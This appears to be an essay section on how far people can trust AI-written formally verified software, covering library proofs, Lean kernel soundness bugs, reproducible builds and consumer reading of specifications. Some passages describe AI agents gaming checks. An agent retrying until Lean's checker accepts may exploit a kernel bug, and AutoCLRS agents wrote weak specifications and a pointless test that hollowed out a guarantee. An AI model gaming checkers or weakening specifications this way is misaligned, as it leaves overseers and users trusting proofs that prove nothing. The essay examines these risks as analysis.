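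Because Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled code, they did not have to trust the compiler or rewrite any library in a language designed for proof. RISC-V made the work easier because its instructions are few and regular. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates this with strcmp, a function that compares two pieces of text. In musl, the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, strcmp compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, with four jumps. In glibc, the C library on most Linux computers, the version for one recent x86 processor has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps.

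### The faults they found, and what they published

When a library has a bug, the proof fails. Suppose the code writes a byte to position n of a 100-byte buffer. Claude has to prove that n is always below 100, which is impossible if some input makes n equal to 100. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

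A proof completed after a bug is fixed covers only the repaired code, so users don't benefit until the library's maintainers accept the fix and the users install it. Maintainers also need to review these fixes for more than crashes, because the simplest way to stop a crash is to reject the input that causes it, and the no-crash property would still hold if that input were a valid file.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing selected materials: proofs for the entry points that needed no code changes, specifications for the entry points it could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. Anthropic also invited others to check the work. Publishing the unproved specifications is unusual and useful, because it shows maintainers where the proof effort stopped. Outsiders have less to check for the repaired libraries.

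The project also produced two results that cover more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the zlib format, a stronger guarantee than lean-zip's round trip. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

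### What someone with an ordinary computer may infer

The conditions of the proof differ in almost every respect from those on an ordinary Linux laptop where someone runs a word processor that uses libexpat.

| In the proof | On the laptop | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V instructions | x86 or ARM instructions | The compiler produces different code, which may have different faults |
| One self-contained file, with musl | Libraries loaded when the program starts, usually with glibc | The program runs library code that nobody proved anything about |
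| A single thread | Often several threads at once | Two threads may change the same data at the same moment |
| Calls made by the fuzz test | Calls made by the word processor | The word processor may call other functions, or the same ones in another order |
| Inputs under 64 MB and a fixed amount of memory | Files of any size, and memory that other programs also use | A large file or a failed request for memory may lead to untested code |
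| The proved version | Whatever version the laptop has | It may lack the fixes |

Anthropic acknowledges the main differences between the software the proof covers and the software people run. Leip quotes the company as saying that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM, with glibc. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic loading and misbehaving hardware as risks that nobody has formalised.

So the proof is good evidence about the software on this person's laptop, but not a theorem about it. Most memory errors in C come from mistakes in the source code, such as a missing length check, and the same mistake would usually have made the RISC-V proof fail. If the laptop has the same source version, including any fixes, such mistakes are much less likely in the parts that the tests reach. This is far more assurance than ordinary fuzzing can offer. Removing other protections, such as the sandbox that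 stops a faulty program from touching the rest of the system, would still be a mistake.

Other teams are already closing some of these gaps. Leip describes a proof in Lean, by the security companies Zellic and V12, about an x86 program that includes glibc. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The project began in mid-September 2026 and published this result on 30 October. But the proof holds only if the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, the kernel never refuses certain requests for memory, and nothing outside the process interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

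The proof in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to covering the software that people run. Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app, for the ARM instructions that phones use. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents worked on the unmodified code and wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

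Those 26,000 lines are a lot to read, but part of them describes the processor, and proofs about other programs can reuse that description. Leip argues more generally that people do the work on a system model and the checker once, and each new program adds only its own specification. But one mistake in a shared model weakens every proof that uses it.

### Where the faults in verified software were

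Two older studies looked for faults in software that researchers had already proved correct, and both found some. The location of the faults is more informative than their number.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when messages get lost. The researchers found 16 faults by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the users. Some of these could crash a server or lose data.

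Three faults were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. A bank's system could meet that specification and still take 30 from an account twice because the customer's phone had repeated the request. The remaining two faults were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover had crashed. The researchers found no faults in the proved protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right.

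Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

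CompCert's results were much better. Six of its faults were in a then-unverified part of the compiler that reads C source. One of them concerned the expression −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert evaluated it as false. The comparison would be false if −1 were treated as an unsigned number, because it would become 4,294,967,295.

Another two faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model omitted this limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with −44,432 in the field. The proof did not rule this out, but the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. Yang and colleagues also saw a handful of crashes in which CompCert produced no program.

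| Study | Proved part | Specification or system model | Verification tools | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert (crashes excluded) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the code where the faults had been. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

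Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, has compared this experience with the fuzzing of lean-zip in 2026, which also exposed faults only in unverified code. These results are encouraging, but they count only the faults that people happened to find, and anyone who judges software by its specification will miss a fault that the specification permits. It seems reasonable to expect most of the remaining faults in AI-written software to be in the unverified code too, so a producer should spend its testing effort there.

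### A false theorem that Lean accepted

All this assumes that the proof checker is right. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof of something false.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a computer-checked refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for instance, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The refutation had none of the markers that Lean requires where a proof has a gap, but it was wrong. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to Lean's postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

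The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions that place one data type inside another. Lean lets people attach a label to a type that its data never uses. For example, an amount of money might carry the label "euros" while the data is just the number 30. The kernel did not fully check such labels in these definitions, so it could accept something that made no sense. A producer could have used the bug to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows, and so "prove" that the do-nothing program moves 30 from A to B.

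The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the attack as one that a malicious proof generator could carry out. It worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people you don't trust. An honest author would be very unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof may find it without anyone intending an attack.

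Independent checkers should help here, but their record in this case is mixed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the false refutation. Kumar's proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had fixed only very recently. The second checker made it harder to get a false proof accepted, because the proof had to exploit a different bug in each program, but one person with AI assistance still managed to do it.

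More such bugs have turned up. Six days before the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a repair for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

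AI is finding these bugs quickly, which helps improve the checkers in the long run but causes problems for people who rely on them now. The practical response is to check important proofs with several up-to-date checkers and recheck them after each bug fix. Only people who have the proof can do that, which is a strong reason to publish the proof as well as the checker's result.

### Is the installed program the one proved?

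The program on a user's computer may differ from the one the proof is about. In 2024, for example, someone who had become a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression library, added a script to its release archive that was not in the public source repository. On some Linux systems, the script built a back door into the library. A proof about the code in the repository would not have covered the back door.

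*Reproducible builds* address this problem. The producer publishes the source code and exact build instructions, written so that anyone who follows them gets the same file down to the last bit. Outsiders then build the program themselves and compare the results. To make this easy, they compare *hashes*, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file and that change if any part of the file changes. For the bank's app it could work like this:

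1. The producer signs a record containing the hash of the app, the specification, the assumptions and the versions of the checkers that accepted the proof.
2. The producer enters the record in a public log that nobody can quietly edit, so it can't show different records to different customers.
3. Independent builders confirm that the published source gives a file with that hash.
4. The customer's phone calculates the hash of the app and looks for it in the log before running it.

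The phone can do this automatically, so the customer does not have to understand any of it. But a matching hash shows only that the files are identical. If everybody uses the same faulty compiler, they will all get the same faulty file.

The compiler may even be malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can secretly add a back door to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without the back door appearing in their source code. The defence is *bootstrapping*, which starts from a program small enough for people to inspect and uses it to build a series of larger compilers. In *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, Bressers (2026) discusses this with the founders of Caution, a verifiable computing company, and considers it a challenge that almost nobody thinks about any more, although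 usable solutions exist.

Proofs about machine code avoid the difficulty with compilers, because the theorem is about particular bytes. The user only has to confirm that the installed file contains those bytes, though the check must also include every library the program loads at startup.

The hardest case is software on somebody else's computer. The program that moves the money runs at the bank, so the customer cannot calculate its hash. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, a method called *remote attestation*. The customer's phone could compare that statement with the public log, but the customer would then have to trust the maker of the processor and its signing keys.

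### When the software changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. What an update requires depends on what has changed.

If a developer makes the transfer faster, the specification stays the same and only the proof needs updating. Programmers call this *proof repair*, and Fedorin lists it among the subjects that designers of verifiable languages should consider. AI agents have made proof repair much easier, as the repeated rewrites of lean-zip showed. If the bank instead introduces a fee of 1 for each transfer, A has to fall by 31 when B rises by 30. The old specification forbids this, so the proof fails, as it should. Somebody has to change the specification, and everyone who relied on the old one has to decide whether to accept the new one.

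A compiler update does not affect a proof about source code, although it can change the compiled program. A proof about machine code is more fragile. One extra instruction near the start can shift the position of everything after it, so the producer may have to redo the proof even if the source is unchanged. This matters less if AI can redo it overnight. An operating system update or a new phone model changes neither the program nor the proof, but it may make one of the proof's assumptions false. A checker can report this only if the assumptions are listed in a form it can read.

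A formal model built for a proof can also help with later updates that nobody proves correct. Tolmach and Klaus point out that the model can serve as a reference in tests. Testers give the new version and the model the same inputs, and any difference is either a bug or a change that somebody should have written down.

Requiring a proof for all software can delay urgent repairs. Suppose attackers start exploiting a fault that the specification does not exclude, and the producer can fix it in an hour but needs a week for the new proof. A phone that runs only proved software would keep the dangerous version for that week. Most users would be safer with the unproved repair, so the rules need an exception for emergencies, and the record should state that the proof is missing.

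An attacker can also misuse an old proof. If version 5 of the app was proved against a specification with a hole in it, and version 6 closes the hole, the proof for version 5 is still valid. An attacker who gets the phone to reinstall version 5 brings back the hole, and the proof and signature are both genuine. The signed record therefore needs an expiry date, or the producer needs a way to withdraw it.

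## Whether a published specification protects people who never read it

A customer's phone can confirm that it runs the program a proof covers, but not that the specification is any good, and most customers won't check the specification themselves. They might still be safe if a few careful people do, because a bank that gives everyone the same app can't satisfy those people without helping everyone else. Lawyers and economists have debated this argument for decades, mostly as it applies to contracts.

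### How a few readers could protect everyone

In 1979 the usual legal test for whether consumers needed help was whether a typical consumer knew enough to choose well. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, thought this was the wrong test. Some customers compare offers carefully and others hardly at all, but a seller with many customers usually can't afford to find out which ones compare, or to draft a different contract for each group. If enough customers compare, the seller has to compete for them, and everyone else gets the same terms.

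The number of readers needed to protect everyone else depends on what a guarantee costs and how much the bank earns from each customer. Suppose a bank has 1,000 potential customers, earns 50 from each, and would spend 1 per customer, or 1,000 in all, on an extra guarantee. Losing 20 customers would also cost it 1,000, so it should offer the guarantee if more than 20 readers would go elsewhere without it. If only two would leave, the bank would lose just 100 by not offering it.

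People who read a specification can protect other customers only if they also want roughly what those customers want. Schwartz and Wilde saw no reason to think that the two groups differ much, but with software they may. A security expert comparing banking apps might insist on a rule about who owns each account without considering couples who share one. The readers must also be able to choose another product, and an employee who has to use the company's payroll system can't.

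With software, people who read a specification must also be able to warn others about problems they find. If only a handful of people read it, the bank won't worry about losing their business alone.

### Licences that almost nobody opens

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested the argument on software licences, which buyers can read online before they pay. They tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

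The bank in the example needed 20 readers in 1,000. In an earlier, 2009 version of the study, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost real sellers to offer one better term, maintenance and support. By their estimate, sellers would be better off losing every customer who reads the terms than offering it, and this would probably hold with ten or even a hundred times as many readers.

Making licences easier to find doesn't seem to help. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying them more prominently had little effect on how many people read them. Those who did read a licence were just as likely to buy the product if the terms were one-sided, which gives the seller no reason to change them. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* mentions that PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering money to people who read it and got in touch, and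 that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

None of this proves that the licences were bad. Bakos and colleagues point out that sellers may also behave well to protect their reputations. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and free programs, so they seem to look harder when they have more reason to be suspicious.

Strengthening a specification may also be more profitable than improving support, because support costs the seller something for every customer, while a producer can write and prove a stronger postcondition once. Suppose this costs 10,000 and a million people are choosing a bank. If two in every 1,000 read the specification and would refuse a weak one, the bank would gain 2,000 customers, worth 100,000 in total, by strengthening it. This works only for popular software, and only for guarantees with no continuing cost. A promise never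 to sell customers' data does have a continuing cost, because the bank gives up income from every customer every year.

### Labels that people might read

App stores have tried replacing long documents with short ones. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label that lists what data an app collects and for what purposes. Apple does not verify the labels. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data each app sent against its label. The two did not match for 3,423 apps, or two-thirds of those tested, usually because the label left something out. The share among all apps may be lower, because the researchers picked apps that used sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies.

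Many developers probably didn't know their labels were wrong. Apps contain components from other companies, and developers rely on those companies to explain what the components collect. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 such explanations and found 14 of them incorrect, incomplete or vague. Flurry, a component that measures how people use an app, collected precise locations in 76 apps, but its instructions didn't tell developers to declare this.

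Proofs have an advantage here if they cover Flurry's code. An attempt to prove that an app never sends anyone's location would fail at that code. But if the developer assumed that Flurry's own description was true instead of including the code, the published specification would be as wrong as the label.

### Heartbleed

Users of open-source software rely on a similar hope, that someone among all the people who can read the code will notice its faults. The best-known failure of that hope is Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that reviewers missed for two years. The faulty code handled a "heartbeat", in which one computer sends another a short message along with its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection still works. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back that byte and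 thousands of others next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

According to The Register (2014), perhaps only two people studied the code that contained the Heartbleed bug before other software makers adopted it. Robin Seggelmann wrote it, and Stephen Henson reviewed it for OpenSSL. Durumeric says in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the bug exposed up to half of all popular websites with encrypted connections. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that making code visible doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

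Neglect only partly explains why Heartbleed went undetected. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* reports that people and tools were looking for this kind of flaw, but no tool known at the time had found it.

OpenSSL broke a rule that was already public. The internet standard for heartbeats, published in 2012, requires a computer to discard any message whose stated length is too large. But the rule was written in English, so no verifier could check the code against it. If the standard had stated the rule in a form that a verifier could use, nobody would have needed to notice the error themselves, although somebody would still have had to run the verifier on OpenSSL. This is a strong argument for Philipp's proposal that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications.

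### Proofs that anyone may check

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. In November, Xena, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, explained what readers should check before believing such a result.

Anyone checking a result should start with what its Lean file states. Of 290 results that came with Lean files, around 38 had a file that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. For instance, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who heard that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would naturally assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

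Even when the file states the right theorem, its meaning depends on how the terms in it are defined. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. The theorem's statement is only a few lines long but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. They are part of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library whose developers say they aren't trying to curate mathematics as people do for Mathlib, Lean's main library.

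Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. An ordinary computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. In principle anyone can repeat the check, but in this case an independent reader needed the producer's help.

Xena's author expects these results to pass the tests and complains only that nobody has done all of them yet. Outsiders have already questioned at least one result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid motion doesn't correspond to the written proof that accompanies it. The Lean theorem can still be right, but it doesn't show that the written argument is. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification*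 (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and predict that people won't be able to keep up with the growing number of unread papers.

All this concerns mathematics, but anyone who wants to rely on a published specification also has to find out what the main statement covers, check the definitions behind it and run the proof. Mathematics is probably the easier case, because the theorems are famous, each has an accepted version in ordinary language for comparison, and a mathematician who found a mistake in one would become well known.

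In mathematics, the proof itself can also be evidence that the definitions are right, and Xena describes it as the best sign that Axiom's are. If one of the groups on the list were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be wrong, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. Software developers often don't get this evidence, because a mistake that weakens a specification makes the proof easier.

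### A request for readers

Some producers ask outsiders for help. Swamy's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* describes AutoCLRS, a Microsoft project in which AI agents wrote and verified 52 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. The agents produced more than 100,000 lines in about a month. People need to read roughly 5,000 of those lines, which are specifications. Swamy wrote none of it, but repeatedly criticised the specifications and told the agents to strengthen them.

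The agents' work on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other point, shows why this was necessary. Suppose the road from A to B is 4 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km, and a direct road from A to C is 9 km. The shortest distances from A are then 0 km to A itself, 4 km to B and 7 km to C.

| Version | What it required of the distances | A wrong answer that it allowed |
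|---|---|---|
| First | The distance from A to itself is at most 0 | 0, 1,000, −6 |
| Intermediate | No distance is longer than the true shortest one | 0, 0, 0 |
| Final | Every distance equals the true shortest one | None |

Swamy calls the first version "laughably weak". Another version added a pointless test at the end of the program and guaranteed one important property only if that test passed. Several rounds of AI review missed this, but Swamy noticed it. Dijkstra's algorithm alone took about a dozen rounds of comments.

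Many of the other specifications still need human review, and Swamy invites outsiders to help. Some of Swamy's colleagues and other reviewers have reported problems on the project's public site, and agents have made corrections in response. But agents on several other projects have already consulted AutoCLRS as a guide to writing proofs, so its specifications are in use before anyone has finished reading them. The algorithms come from a textbook that generations of programmers have studied, so many people could review the specifications, but a company that asked the public to review its billing software would find far fewer people able to do so.

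### Smart contracts

*Smart contracts*, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically, meet the conditions for shared reading unusually well. The code is often public, everyone who uses a contract runs the same version, and news of a fault spreads within hours. The rules used for verification are often public too, such as CertiK's ten properties for token transfers. Readers also have a strong motive to look for bugs, because some projects pay for bug reports and a thief who finds a bug first can take the money.

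Large losses still happen. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending service with public code that several firms had audited. Customers could borrow against their deposits, and the program was supposed to check after each risky action that they could still cover their debts. The function that let customers donate deposits to Euler's reserves lacked this check. The attacker borrowed heavily, gave away deposits that secured the loans, and used a second account to buy the first account's remaining deposits at a discount. The attacker later returned most of the money.

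This could not have happened under a rule that no customer's own action may leave their account owing more than it is worth. Nobody can have proved that the final code obeyed this rule, because it didn't. Either no one had stated the rule, or no one had checked the code against it after the donation function was added.

Balancer, a currency exchange, lost more than $100 million in November 2025. It had published reviews by several firms, including Certora. The fault was in how the program rounded numbers. If the exact price of a trade is 9.9 units and the program rounds it down to 9, the customer saves about 9%. The same error is negligible in a trade of billions of units, so the attacker first reduced the pool to tiny amounts and then traded repeatedly. A suitable rule would be that no trade may reduce the value of the pool's shares. Even with this rule, a tool could have missed the fault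 if it had replaced the program's arithmetic with exact fractions to make the proof easier.

In both cases, publication gave thieves and honest readers the same material, and the thieves got more out of it. Attackers can even use proved rules to tell where not to look. As a result, honest readers may discover a missing rule only after it has led to a loss. This still isn't a good reason to keep specifications secret, since attackers can study the code anyway.

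### Turning one finding into a test for everyone

Specifications differ most from fine print in what happens after somebody finds a problem. A warning about an unfair licence helps only people who hear it, and they have to read the next licence for themselves. With specifications, machines can do the rest:

1. A reader notices that one lending service's specification allows customers to bankrupt their own accounts.
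2. The reader writes a small faulty program that obeys the specification and lets them do so.
3. A tool checks whether any other lending service's specification also accepts the faulty program.
4. Every service whose specification does so learns that it needs another rule.

For this to work, specifications have to describe the same things in the same way. If one bank's "balance" includes money that hasn't arrived yet and another's doesn't, somebody has to adapt the test. CertiK could write one list of properties for thousands of tokens because they follow a common standard.

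Something similar happened on a small scale after Xena's post. About two hours later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a reader on the social network Mathstodon, named another OpenAI paper whose Lean file seemed to have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes how a small website used the post's questions to test its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has corrected those statements.

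### When everyone has an AI that reads

A customer's own AI could also read every specification before the customer chooses a bank, so joining the informed minority would take little effort. In one of the models that Schwartz and Wilde describe, every customer bears some cost to compare offers. Suppose checking another bank takes time worth 5. A bank can then raise its charges by 4 without losing anyone. Once every bank has done this, each can do it again, until charges reach the most that customers will pay. But if a large group of customers can compare at no cost, any bank that raises its charges loses them, and only the competitive price lasts. Schwartz and Wilde thought this result was of little use to lawmakers, because everyone's time is worth something. An AI that reads specifications for a fraction of a cent would bring the cost of comparing close to zero.

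Language models are already used to read more published documents than any person would. Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, used them to compare the privacy policies of 7,770 popular Android games with the games' privacy labels, and found discrepancies in nearly 53%. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, made the same comparison for 6,051 apps and found at least one mismatch in over 90%.

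The 90% figure shows how easily an AI reader could raise too many alarms. Khatun and Bello's model scored about 92% when tested on identifying which data an app collects. Each app requires 28 comparisons, one for collection and one for sharing of each of 14 types of data. The score isn't a simple error rate, but if the model got 8% of the comparisons wrong at random, about 90% of apps with perfect labels would seem to have a mismatch. Their finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagree is more convincing, because it is well above what such errors would produce. Still, customers will soon ignore an assistant that objects to nine banking apps in ten, mostly by mistake.

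A machine can read a formal specification more accurately than a privacy policy, because a solver can determine exactly what the specification implies. It is harder for the assistant to notice what is missing. It could find some omissions by comparing competitors' specifications, though not a rule that all of them left out. If four banks guarantee that only an account's owner can move the money and a fifth doesn't, the assistant can point this out even to a customer who would never have thought of it.

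### Whom the reader works for, and who pays

An assistant that reads the specification for a customer may not serve the customer's interests. It might be supplied by the bank as part of the app, by a phone maker that runs a competing payment service, or by a company that earns money by recommending banks. The customer can't easily tell whether the assistant failed to mention that a specification was weak, because they used it to avoid reading the specification themselves.

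If a million customers rely on the same assistant to read the specification, they will all miss whatever it misses, even if it is honest. The bank can test different versions of its specification on that assistant until the assistant approves one, which is much easier than satisfying a thousand independent people. The bank could also recognise the assistant and show it a better document than other readers get, unless a public log records every released specification.

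Someone also has to pay for careful reading, and the people who benefit have little reason to. Suppose examining a bank's specification costs $10,000 and the result is worth $1 to each of a million customers. The examination is worth a hundred times what it costs, but no single customer would buy it. OpenSSL had this problem. It protected a large part of the internet's traffic, but its foundation received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies did pay for support and for features they wanted, but according to Marquess, quoted by Portside, the project had never had a security audit.

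Producers have the money, but they would be paying for criticism of their own work. An auditor who is liable for a wrong opinion has a better motive to find gaps, as would an insurer that covers customers' losses. Rewards for reported gaps can also work, if the producer pays for a missing rule before anyone has lost money through it. Banks could also share the cost of a common set of faulty programs that every banking specification must reject. Each new bank could use the whole set from its first day, and banks would pay for each new gap only once.
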